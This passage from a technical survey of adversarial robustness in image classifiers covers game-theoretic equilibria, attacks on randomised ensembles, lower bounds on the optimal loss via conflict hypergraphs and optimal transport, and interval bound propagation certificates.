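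With a3 in the game, the defender's best mixture makes her expected losses to a1 and a3 equal. Solving $0.6 - 0.4p = 0.3 + 0.6p$ gives $p = 0.3$ and a value of 0.48. The attacker can guarantee an expected loss of 0.48, whichever classifier the defender uses, by playing a1 with probability 0.6 and a3 with probability 0.4.

The defender expected to lose 0.40 but loses 0.60. Of the extra 0.20, 0.08 was unavoidable because the full game is harder for her than the one she solved. The other 0.12 comes from using a mixture suited to the game she solved instead of one suited to the full game.

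### Leaving out attacks, classifiers or both

Removing attacks can only lower the value. For any given mixture, the worst loss over fewer attacks is at most the worst loss over all of them, by the same nested-set inequality that applies to a single classifier. As this is true of every mixture, it is also true of the best one. Removing classifiers can only raise the value, because the defender has fewer mixtures to choose from:

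$$V(F,A') \le V(F,A) \le V(F',A) \qquad \text{for } A' \subseteq A,\; F' \subseteq F.$$

In the example, the value without a3 is 0.40, a correct lower bound on the value with a3, 0.48, so no mixture of the two classifiers can guarantee a loss below 0.40. The equal mixture achieves 0.40 when a3 is omitted, but the bound does not limit its loss when the attacker can use a3.

If an evaluator removes both attacks and classifiers, the resulting game value may be too high or too low. With only classifier 1 and attacks a1 and a2, the value is 0.6. With only classifier 2 and attacks a2 and a3, it is 0.3. Ordinary adversarial training restricts both sides, since it searches one family of networks and tests them with one kind of attack. The trained network's error under PGD is a lower bound on that network's worst-case loss, but it does not bound what the best classifier could achieve. To prove a limit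 on every classifier using a limited set of attacks, an evaluator must keep the full set of classifiers. Researchers do this with conflict hypergraphs, which record groups of examples that no classifier can get right together.

### The double oracle algorithm

The double oracle algorithm adds strategies as they become relevant, so a player doesn't have to list them all in advance. It starts with a few classifiers and a few attacks and solves that small game. It then searches the full sets for each player's best response to the other's current mixture, adds both responses to the small game and solves it again. It stops when neither player can gain from a new strategy.

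Each round also gives bounds on the value of the full game. The defender's current mixture $p$ guarantees that she loses no more than its worst loss over all attacks, so this loss is an upper bound. The attacker's mixture $q$ guarantees him the lowest loss that any classifier has against it, which is a lower bound. The difference is the exploitability of the pair, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best responses:

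$$\max_{a \in A} L(p,a) \;-\; \min_{f \in F} L(f,q).$$

Here $L(p,a)$ and $L(f,q)$ are averages over the mixtures. Exploitability is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Starting from classifier 1 and attack a1, the algorithm takes three rounds on the loss table:

| Round | Classifiers | Attacks | Value of the small game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | a3 |
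| 2 | 1 | a1, a3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | classifier 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | a1, a3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | nothing |

The small game's value goes from well below the true value of 0.48 to well above it, which can happen when both strategy sets are incomplete. The bounds are correct in every round. The algorithm never adds a2, because in the last round a2 would earn the attacker only 0.32.

When the strategy sets are finite, the algorithm must stop because each round adds a new strategy. With neural networks, finding the defender's best response requires training another network, and finding the attacker's requires solving the search problem that makes robustness hard to measure.

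### When the attacker's best response is inexact

The upper bound is sound only if the attacker's best response is exact. Suppose the attack search cannot find a3, perhaps because classifier 1 masks its gradients there. Starting again from classifier 1 and a1, the search finds a2, and the algorithm adds it. The defender responds with classifier 2. At the small game's equilibrium, both sides now mix their strategies equally, and the value is 0.40. The search finds no better attack, so the algorithm stops and reports an exploitability of zero. The true exploitability is $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$.

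Defender errors also lower the reported exploitability. If training doesn't find the best classifier against $q$, the loss of the classifier it finds is too high to serve as a lower bound. The reported exploitability therefore never exceeds the true value, and it can be zero even when the strategies are far from any equilibrium. If the attack provably falls short of the best response by at most $\delta$, adding $\delta$ restores the upper bound, but such a proof would itself be a kind of certificate.

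Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, include this error in the guarantee for a related algorithm, which finds the best mixing probabilities for $n$ given classifiers. At each step, an attack approximates the best response to the current mixture, and the algorithm shifts probability away from the classifiers that did badly. After $T$ steps, the worst-case loss of the best mixture so far exceeds the optimum by at most

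$$2\delta + 2M\sqrt{n/T},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ limits how far the attack's effect on each classifier can differ from that of an exact best response. With four classifiers, 10,000 steps and $M = 1$, the second term is 0.04. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the first term is 0.10, and no amount of further computation reduces it.

### Verifying an ensemble against randomised attacks

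In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) look for exact answers. In their game, the attacker first sets the probability of using each attack, and the defender then picks the one classifier that does best over the whole data set. The ensemble is robust at level $\alpha$ if no randomised attack causes an average loss of $\alpha$ or more for every classifier.

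By the minimax theorem, this means some mixture of the classifiers keeps the loss below $\alpha$ against every attack. The mixture in use may do worse. For example, the ensemble in the loss table has a value of 0.48, so it is robust at level 0.5, but its equal mixture has a loss of 0.60 against a3.

The attacker has infinitely many possible attacks but needs only finitely many of them. With $N$ images, an attack causes between 0 and $N$ errors in each classifier. If, for every classifier, two attacks cause the same number of errors, the attacker can drop one and give its probability to the other. With $k$ classifiers, he therefore needs at most $(N+1)^k$ attacks, or 10,201 for 100 images and two classifiers. By a standard result in linear programming, he can play optimally by mixing at most $k$ of these, but an evaluator still has to find them.

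Finding omitted attacker strategies is hard in general. Gross and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a randomised attack can force a given loss on every member of an ensemble. Their proof builds on the known hardness of verifying a single ReLU network. They construct an ensemble in which one change to one data point can fool every member if and only if some input to the ReLU network within given ranges produces an output within given ranges.

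Verification may still be feasible for particular ensembles. Gross and colleagues first wrote the problem as logical constraints for a solver, but this approach worked only for small examples. Their second version used mixed-integer linear programming and gave more promising results on ensembles of two-label classifiers for digits and German traffic signs.

### Equilibria with and without randomness

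Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, asked whether any single classifier could be in equilibrium with an attack. They considered problems with two labels, classifiers with continuous scores, and an attacker who doesn't randomise and can move each input only a limited distance. They also penalised the attacker based on either the share of inputs altered or the average distance moved. Without a penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist. For example, if the inputs with each label follow a bell curve, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary between the labels without changing which boundary is best.

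With a penalty, no equilibrium exists between a single classifier and a single attack. Suppose the penalty depends on the share of inputs altered. The attacker will then alter only inputs he can move across the boundary. He moves the positive examples out of a strip on the positive side of the boundary and leaves any negative examples there, since the classifier already gets them wrong. The defender now does better by labelling the strip negative, and once she does, the attacker wants a different attack.

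Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier is the most robust against every attack, but a deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case loss. In the loss table, one player also always wants to switch when neither randomises, yet classifier 2 has a lower worst-case loss (0.6) than classifier 1 (0.9).

They also prove that randomising between a classifier and the best response to its optimal attack can help. A mixture that uses the original classifier most of the time and the new one occasionally has a strictly lower worst-case loss, counting the penalty, than the original alone. In their toy example, an attacker can get 8 points misclassified. Adversarial training stops 5 of those attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. Using each classifier half the time makes 6 of the old attacks fail half the time and adds 3 new ones that work half the time,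 for an average of 6.5. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, which may be tiny, and it requires exact best responses from both players.

Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and allow any number of labels. Their attacker may pick substitutes at random within a fixed distance. They assume that the loss is nonnegative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it cannot jump up as the input moves away from a point. With two labels, classification error meets this last condition if the network is continuous and a tie counts as an error. Under these assumptions, the lowest loss that a randomised defender can guarantee equals the highest loss that a randomised attacker can guarantee. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, and the defender has one if the set of classifiers is finite. With infinitely many classifiers, the defender is sure to have an optimal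 mixture only under further conditions, which classification error generally fails to meet. Otherwise she may have to settle for a mixture that comes as close to the optimum as she likes.

One of their examples has three points on a line. A point at 0, with a negative label, occurs half the time. Points at $-1$ and $1$, both positive, occur a quarter of the time each. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below $-0.5$ positive, and the other labels everything above $0.5$ positive. Each is wrong a quarter of the time without an attack and always wrong under attack. If the defender chooses between them by coin toss, the attacker can still move both positive points to 0, where both classifiers label them negative. But the attacker can move the point at 0 only left, which fools the first classifier, or right, which fools the second. The expected loss is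 $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

If the attacker always moved the point at 0 to the right, the defender could switch to the classifier that handles this move correctly and lose only 0.5. To prevent that, the attacker tosses a coin as well. Randomising helps the attacker only because the defender might respond to his choice, so a test of a fixed mixture doesn't need randomised attacks.

Their theorem does not provide a practical way to find the equilibrium for neural networks. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 with a heuristic version of their algorithm. Robust accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than with ordinary adversarial training, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues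 point out that earlier methods limited players to finite sets or particular families of strategies. Their algorithm updates the networks as well as their probabilities and draws adversarial examples with a noisy form of PGD. They prove that it converges to an equilibrium in the limit of infinitely small steps. The proof doesn't directly cover actual runs, which take finite steps with a fixed number of networks.

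Under strong enough assumptions, omitting attacks does not weaken the attacker. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) studies a defender who adds a shift to each input, chosen without looking at the input. It assumes that the boundary between two labels is flat within twice the attacker's limit of every data point. The attacker's best direction is then the shortest way across the boundary, whatever the defender adds. The $\ell_2$ version of FGSM takes that step, so it is a best response to every defence in the game. It is in equilibrium with a type of randomised smoothing that draws the shift from the set of best ones, and a fixed shift from that set is also optimal for the defender. These results depend on the flat boundary and on the defender being unable to adapt the shift to the input.

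### Attacking randomised ensembles

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially and a second one normally on adversarial examples made against the first, then randomly picks one of the two for each query. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a mixture that used the second network 20% of the time had 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. They attacked the mixture with a version of PGD that averages the loss over the two networks, weighted by their exact probabilities, as is usually advised for randomised defences.

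Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that averaging the loss can make PGD miss the strongest attack. Suppose two linear classifiers are used equally often, and the attacker can change the input by an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1. A change of at least 0.8 in direction 1 fools the first classifier, and a change of at least 0.8 in direction 2, at right angles to direction 1, fools the second. The attacker can fool either classifier, for an expected loss of 0.5, but not both, because that would take a change of length 1.13.

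PGD on the average cross-entropy in effect attacks an average classifier that the defender never uses. It moves diagonally between the two directions. When it reaches the limit, it has moved only 0.71 in each, so it fools neither classifier and measures a loss of 0. More steps don't help, because the diagonal change has a higher average cross-entropy (0.648) than a change that fools one classifier (0.585).

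Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most often. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary, adds a step that should cross it, and scales the total change back to the allowed limit. It keeps the new change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two labels, they prove that if every member classifies the original input correctly and some allowed change fools at least one, ARC will find such a change, though not necessarily the most damaging one. They have no such guarantee for deep networks, so ARC gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy there.

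They trained new mixtures with BAT and compared the two attacks. The limit was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Single network, PGD | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
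| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The table alone doesn't prove that the mixtures are less robust than single networks, because the single networks faced a different attack. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC with a range of mixing probabilities. Accuracy was always highest when the system used only the first network, so the randomisation had lowered accuracy.

Some of the usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Under averaged PGD, the ResNet-20 mixture had 62.95% accuracy with ten random restarts, slightly higher than the 61.10% without them. The attack keeps the change from whichever restart gives the highest average cross-entropy, and that change may fool neither network.

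Dbouk and Shanbhag found a larger gap for three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes networks vulnerable to different attacks. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the others but misclassified all of those made against itself. When the three were used equally often, their accuracy was 43.36% under averaged PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

### When mixing two classifiers helps

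The failure of BAT left open whether randomised ensembles could work at all. For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an exact condition. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the classifiers' own worst-case losses, and let $c$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if

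$$c > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

In that case, the best mixture is always 50:50, with a worst-case loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - c)$. Otherwise, the defender should use only the better classifier.

The best probability could be 0.3 in the loss table only because the attacker there had just three strategies, each fixed for the whole data set. A full attacker chooses the best change for each input separately. On the inputs counted in $c$, he attacks whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the loss on these inputs equals the larger of the two probabilities, which is lowest at 0.5. On all other inputs, the loss is either linear in the mixing probability or constant. The total loss therefore has its minimum at 0, 0.5 or 1.

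Suppose that out of 100 images, there are 30 on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. It can fool both at once on 20, only the first on 5, only the second on 10, and neither on 35. The classifiers' worst-case losses are 0.55 and 0.60, and the equal mixture's is 0.425. Now suppose that attacks transfer better, and one change fools both classifiers on 28 of those 30 images. The individual losses stay the same, but the equal mixture's loss rises to 0.565, which is worse than using the first classifier alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that $c$ is hard to make large in practice because adversarial examples transfer so well.

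The theory also casts doubt on BAT's original figure without any new attack. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool BAT's second network on every input. The original test used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. If the first network was as robust as the adversarially trained one in the comparison, the attacker could fool it on at least 58% of the images, leaving an expected accuracy of at most 20% on those. On the other 42%, the attacker could fool the second network, leaving at most 80%. The overall expected accuracy is then at most $0.58 \times 0.2 + 0.42 \times 0.8 \approx 45\%$, below the reported 55%.

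For larger ensembles, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove upper and lower bounds on a mixture's worst-case loss. The loss is never higher than that of the mixture's worst member, which isn't guaranteed for ensembles that average their members' scores. If the members' worst-case losses in increasing order are $\eta_1 \le \eta_2 \le \dots \le \eta_n$, the mixture's loss is at least the smallest of $\eta_1, \eta_2/2, \dots, \eta_n/n$.

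They then designed BARRE, a training method that aims to keep every member robust while making the members vulnerable to different changes. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture so far. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ARC at 8/255. The middle column is for a mixture of networks trained adversarially but independently.

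| Network | Single network | Independent networks, mixed | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixture of 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, mixture of 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, mixture of 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Most of the improvement comes from simply mixing several robust networks, and BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points. The mixture needs more memory than a single network but no more computation per query, because only one member runs each time. The results are far below the theoretical limit, which would allow about 87% accuracy if all four ResNet-18 networks were as robust as the first. The same two researchers designed both the defence and the attack used to test it. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers, so its standard evaluation does not provide an independent check.

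## What can a limited attacker prove about the best possible classifier?

A limited set of attacks can be enough to show that every classifier is vulnerable to some degree. Removing attacks never raises a classifier's worst-case loss, so the lowest loss that any classifier can achieve against the limited set is a sound lower bound on the worst-case loss of every classifier.

The optimal loss $L^*$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier can achieve on given data with given allowed sets. Let $p_v$ be the share of the data that consists of example $v$, with input $x_v$ and label $y_v$, and let $h_y(\tilde x)$ be the probability that a possibly randomised classifier $h$ outputs label $y$ for input $\tilde x$. Then

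$$L^* = \min_h \sum_v p_v \sup_{\tilde x \in S(x_v)} \big(1 - h_{y_v}(\tilde x)\big).$$

The minimum is over all classifiers, including every neural network, so no training method can bring a network's worst-case loss on these data below $L^*$.

### Two labels

Suppose a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 are an $\ell_2$ distance of 5 apart, and the attacker may move each by 2.5. The attacker can then turn either one into the image halfway between them. Whichever label a classifier gives that image, it gets the 3 or the 7 wrong. A second 7 near the same 3 need not add another error, because the classifier can misclassify the 3 and get both 7s right. Pairs are sure to add one error each only if they have no image in common.

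Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, show that this count is exact with two labels. If the largest number of such separate pairs in the data is $M$, the best classifier makes exactly $M$ errors. For finite data, this is essentially an old theorem about matchings in graphs. The largest number of separate pairs equals the smallest number of images whose removal leaves no conflicts, and the best classifier errs only on those images.

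The result also holds when examples have different weights. In Meunier and colleagues' example with three points on a line, choosing between two classifiers by coin toss gave a loss of 0.75. The point at 0 has half the weight and conflicts with both other points, so $L^*$ is 0.5. A classifier that labels everything negative achieves this loss, but it was not one of the two classifiers in the coin toss.

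Bhagoji and colleagues computed $L^*$ for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Adversarially trained networks did worse than the optimum, and training no longer converged beyond $\ell_2$ limits of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the limit had to be much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets before the optimal classifier was reduced to guessing. The CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart, so overlap between allowed sets cannot explain why networks do badly on them.

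The theorem also covers continuous distributions. Suppose each label's inputs are Gaussian, with independent features of variance 1 and a mean of $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit $\beta$ does best by shifting each feature's mean towards zero by $\beta$, or to zero if it is closer than that. Let one feature have a mean of 1, let 100 others have a mean of 0.2, and let $\beta = 0.2$. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses all 101 features and has an error rate of 1.3%. The attacker can reduce the strong feature's mean to 0.8 and the weak features' means to zero, which raises that classifier's error rate to 36%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error rate of 21% under attack, which is optimal, and 16% without an attacker.

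### The conflict hypergraph

With three or more labels, counting pairs is not enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a conflict hypergraph, where an edge can join more than two vertices, unlike in an ordinary graph. The vertices are the examples, and an edge joins any group of examples that have different labels and whose allowed sets all share a point. Single examples also count as edges.

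Let $q_v$ be the lowest probability, over all of $S(x_v)$, with which the classifier gives example $v$ its correct label. At a point shared by all members of an edge, the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1, so their values of $q_v$ do too. This gives a linear program:

$$1 - L^* = \max_{q \ge 0} \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every edge } e.$$

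No other constraints are needed, because any $q$ that satisfies these can be achieved by some classifier. At each input, the classifier assigns label $y$ a probability equal to the largest $q_v$ among the examples labeled $y$ whose allowed sets contain the input. The examples with these largest values, one per label, form an edge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The classifier can put the remainder on any label.

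Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here it is

$$1 - L^* = \min_{z \ge 0} \sum_e z_e \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e \ni v} z_e \ge p_v \;\text{ for every example } v.$$

A solution $z$ describes an attacker strategy. For each edge, the attacker picks one shared point. If the weights $z_e$ of the edges containing $v$ add up to $p_v$, the attacker moves $v$ to the point for edge $e$ with probability $z_e/p_v$. That point then receives weight $z_e from each member of the edge. The members all have different labels, so the classifier can be right about at most $z_e$ of this weight. Summing over edges, its accuracy is at most $\sum_e z_e$.

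This argument works for any $z$ that satisfies the constraints, even one far from optimal. An attacker who considers only some of the edges, or stops optimizing early, still proves that every classifier has a loss of at least $1 - \sum_e z_e$.

### Three equally likely examples

Suppose three equally likely examples have different labels, and each is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 from the other two. Their allowed sets are balls of radius $\epsilon$. Any two balls overlap once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.5, but all three share a point only once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.577.

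Between these two values, the hypergraph has only pairwise conflicts. The classifier can achieve an accuracy of 1/2 by setting every $q_v$ to 1/2. The attacker can prevent any higher accuracy by giving each of the three pairs a weight of 1/6, so $L^* = 1/2$. A deterministic classifier can get at most one of the three examples right, so its loss is at least 2/3. With only two labels, some deterministic classifier always achieves $L^*$.

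At 0.577 and above, the attacker can move all three examples to the same point. The three values of $q_v$ then sum to at most 1, so accuracy is at most 1/3 and $L^*$ rises to 2/3.

Dai and colleagues discuss both cases for general weights, but their text seems to contain a slip. It gives $L^*$ as the maximum of 1/2 and the three weights in the first case, and as the largest weight in the second. By their own linear program, these are values of $1 - L^*$. As printed, equal weights would give a loss of 1/2 without the three-way edge and 1/3 with it, so giving the attacker an extra option would lower the classifier's loss.

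### Leaving out the larger edges

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, so there are about $10^{37}$ groups of images that could form an edge. Dai and colleagues therefore truncate the hypergraph, keeping only edges with at most $m$ members. This removes constraints on the classifier, so the computed loss cannot rise and is still a valid lower bound on $L^*$, though it may be loose. With $m = 2$, the bound for the three examples above is still 1/2 after the true value has risen to 2/3.

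Truncation is equivalent to a game in which the attacker must give the classifier both the altered input and a list of $m$ labels that includes the correct one. In the three-example case, a classifier that sees the common point and a list of two labels can guess correctly half the time. With $m = 1$, the list contains only the correct label, so the loss is zero. When $m$ equals the number of labels, the list rules nothing out and the game is the original one.

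A truncated bound cannot exceed $1 - 1/m$, because setting every $q_v$ to $1/m$ satisfies all the remaining constraints. This cap matters when the attacker is very strong. For example, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, every image can become the same grey, so the optimal loss with ten equally common labels is 90%, but the bound from pairwise edges alone would be only 50%.

Solving every two-label problem separately and combining the results gives a bound that takes less computation. The bound is looser because the attacker in the corresponding game is weaker: he must choose the two labels before he sees the image.

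### How close trained networks come to the optimum

Dai and colleagues first computed $L^*$ exactly for three-label problems with 1,000 training images per label and an $\ell_2$ attacker. They compared it with the loss, under Auto-PGD attack, of networks trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, the network's loss was never much below 0.6 at an attack limit where $L^*$ was near 0. Always answering "ship" would give a loss of 0.67.

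A stronger attack could only widen the gap between the network and the optimum. Larger networks helped only at $\epsilon = 1$, the smallest limit in that test. In another experiment, at $\epsilon = 3$, Dai and colleagues left out the training images that even the optimal classifier could not always get right, and the loss over the whole training set rose from 0.57 to 0.64. These networks date from 2023, and designers now train on far more data, but the optimal loss still holds because it depends only on the images and the allowed sets.

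Computing $L^*$ exactly for all ten labels and the full training sets required too much computation, so Dai and colleagues bounded it from both sides. Their upper bound extends the Caro-Wei theorem. If we put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with, no two kept examples conflict, so some classifier gets all of them right. An example with $d$ conflicts is kept with probability $1/(d+1)$. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number kept, and at least one order keeps that many. The extended version tightens the bound by favouring examples that are more likely to be classified correctly in the pairwise linear program's solution.

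The table gives the computing times for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 4$.

| Method | Bound on $L^*$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of two | lower | 188 seconds |
| Edges of up to three | lower | 10,414 seconds |
| Edges of up to four | lower | unfinished after a day |
| Two-label problems combined | lower | 328 seconds |
| Caro-Wei | upper | 192 seconds |

At small limits, the upper bound was close to the lower bounds from truncation, so leaving out the larger edges had weakened the lower bounds only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 3$, the hypergraph had about 3 million edges of three examples and 10 million of four, and adding them did not change the lower bound. The larger edges are redundant when the pairwise solution sets every $q_v$ to 0 or 1. Among three examples that conflict in pairs, at most one can then have the value 1, so their sum is already at most 1. The larger edges matter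 mainly when many values are near 1/2. In the three-label problems, they made a difference only once the loss exceeded 0.4.

The Caro-Wei bound becomes much looser starting at $\epsilon = 3$ on MNIST and $\epsilon = 4.5$ on CIFAR-10. Below these values, the adversarially trained networks had a much higher loss than the upper bound on $L^*$, so some classifier must do better than they did on the training images.

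### Moving whole distributions

The same problem can be stated without a hypergraph. An attacker who moves examples within their allowed sets turns each label's distribution $\mu_i$ into a new one, $\tilde\mu_i$. At any point, the classifier does best by choosing the label with the most weight there. For finite data, therefore,

$$1 - L^* = \min_{\tilde\mu} \sum_{\tilde x} \max_i \tilde\mu_i(\tilde x).$$

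The attacker tries to move probability mass from different labels onto the same points. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) showed that this is an optimal transport problem with one distribution per label. Its solution gives both the best classifier and the best attack. Earlier, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also used transport theory to derive a lower bound on any classifier's error under attack.

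Transport theory also gives a limit on the error from truncation. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, prove that keeping edges of at most $m$ examples lowers the computed loss by no more than

$$\sum_{k > m} \Big(\frac{k}{m} - 1\Big) \Lambda_k,$$

where $\Lambda_k$ is the total weight that an optimal attack puts on edges of $k$ examples. In the three-example case, $\Lambda_3 = 1/3$ and $m = 2$, so the limit is 1/6, exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. Unfortunately, finding $\Lambda_k$ requires solving the full problem that truncation is meant to avoid.

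Their experiments with small samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 agree with those of Dai and colleagues. With four labels and 50 images each, they could solve the full problem, and using only pairwise edges almost always gave the same answer when the optimal loss was below 30%. Above that, the truncated answer was further from the full one for $\ell_\infty$ attackers than for $\ell_2$ attackers, probably because $\ell_\infty$ balls are cubes. If each pair among three cubes with parallel sides overlaps, all three share a point, so three-way edges are more common.

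They also adapted Sinkhorn's method, which solves a smoothed version of the transport problem and can handle larger limits than linear programming can. Before rounding, the strategy it produces may omit some of the examples' weight, which could make the lower bound on $L^*$ too high. A final rounding step corrects this.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to the losses that people use in training. For cross-entropy, the edge constraints stay the same and the classifier minimizes $-\sum_v p_v \log q_v$. Suppose two conflicting examples have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The classifier that minimizes classification error misclassifies the second example, for a loss of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, setting $q$ to 0 for that example would make the loss infinite, so the best classifier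 sets $q$ to 0.9 and 0.1, for a loss of 0.325. Truncation still gives valid lower bounds. Dai and colleagues had already noted that the same constraints apply to any loss that falls as the correct label's probability rises, and they cite earlier work on cross-entropy with two labels.

### From a sample to new images

All these computed bounds apply to a finite sample. Suppose somebody labels distinct photographs by tossing a coin. If no two are close enough to conflict, $L^*$ for the sample is 0 because a classifier can memorise every label, but no classifier has an expected accuracy above one half on new photographs labelled the same way.

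In MNIST, the optimal loss depends noticeably on the number of images. Dai and colleagues computed it for the digits 1, 4 and 7:

| $\ell_2$ limit | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |

The test set has about 1,000 images per digit, and its figures are close to those for a training sample of that size. The full training set gives higher figures because each image has more chances to conflict with another. The average $L^*$ over random samples is never higher than the optimal loss for the whole population, because the population's best classifier can be used on every sample. The $L^*$ of a single sample can still be higher than the population's optimal loss.

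Similar data can also have different optimal losses. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), an attacker can move examples from all three classes to the same point, and the optimal loss is 2/3. If the third class is slightly too far away to share a point with either of the others, the optimal loss is 1/3, however small the extra distance.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) works from the data distribution instead of a sample. It proves that every classifier must have some error under attack and that this error exceeds the Bayes error, the lowest error possible without an attacker. The distribution of real photographs is unknown, so any figure for this unavoidable error on them depends on an estimate of the distribution.

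Even an exact $L^*$ does not show how safe a particular classifier is. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, Dai and colleagues found an optimal loss of 0, while the best certified network on a leaderboard they consulted had a loss of 60%. (Such leaderboards normally list the proven figure, so the network's actual loss may be lower.) When the optimal loss is 0, a given network's loss can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A positive lower bound can, however, expose a faulty evaluation. If an attack search gives a loss below $L^*$ for the same images and allowed sets, it must have missed adversarial examples.

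## How do certificates cover attacks nobody has tried?

A certificate covers untried attacks by checking a set of outputs that includes every output an attacker could cause. Each allowed input makes the network output a list of scores, one for each label. An over-approximation is a set that contains all of these lists and possibly others. If the correct label has the highest score in every list in this set, no allowed input can change the prediction, whether or not an attack has tried it. If another label has the highest score in some list, the certificate fails, but the network may still be robust, because perhaps no allowed input produces that list. As long as the verifier has no bugs and handles rounding correctly, the only possible error is failing to certify a safe input.

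### Interval bound propagation

The simplest over-approximation keeps only the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these values layer by layer, from the input to the scores. Take a network with one input $x$, which the attacker may set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden units, and the margin is their sum minus 0.3:

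$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7 - x), \qquad m = h_1 + h_2 - 0.3.$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Over the allowed range, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest margin these intervals allow is $0.1 + 0.1 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so IBP cannot certify the network.

The actual margin is 0.1 for every allowed input, because raising $x$ increases $h_1$ by exactly as much as it decreases $h_2$. IBP does not account for this because it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately. Its bound of $-0.1$ combines $h_1 = 0.1$, which occurs only at $x = 0.4$, with $h_2 = 0.1$, which occurs only at $x = 0.6$, so no single input has that margin.

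Cutting the range into pieces limits such impossible combinations. For $x$ between 0.40 and 0.45, $h_1$ is at least 0.10 and $h_2$ at least 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.05. The other three pieces of that width give the same bound, and the four pieces cover every allowed input, so the network is safe. A piece of width $w$ gives a lower bound of $0.1 - w$, so using two pieces would give a bound of zero, which doesn't rule out a tie.

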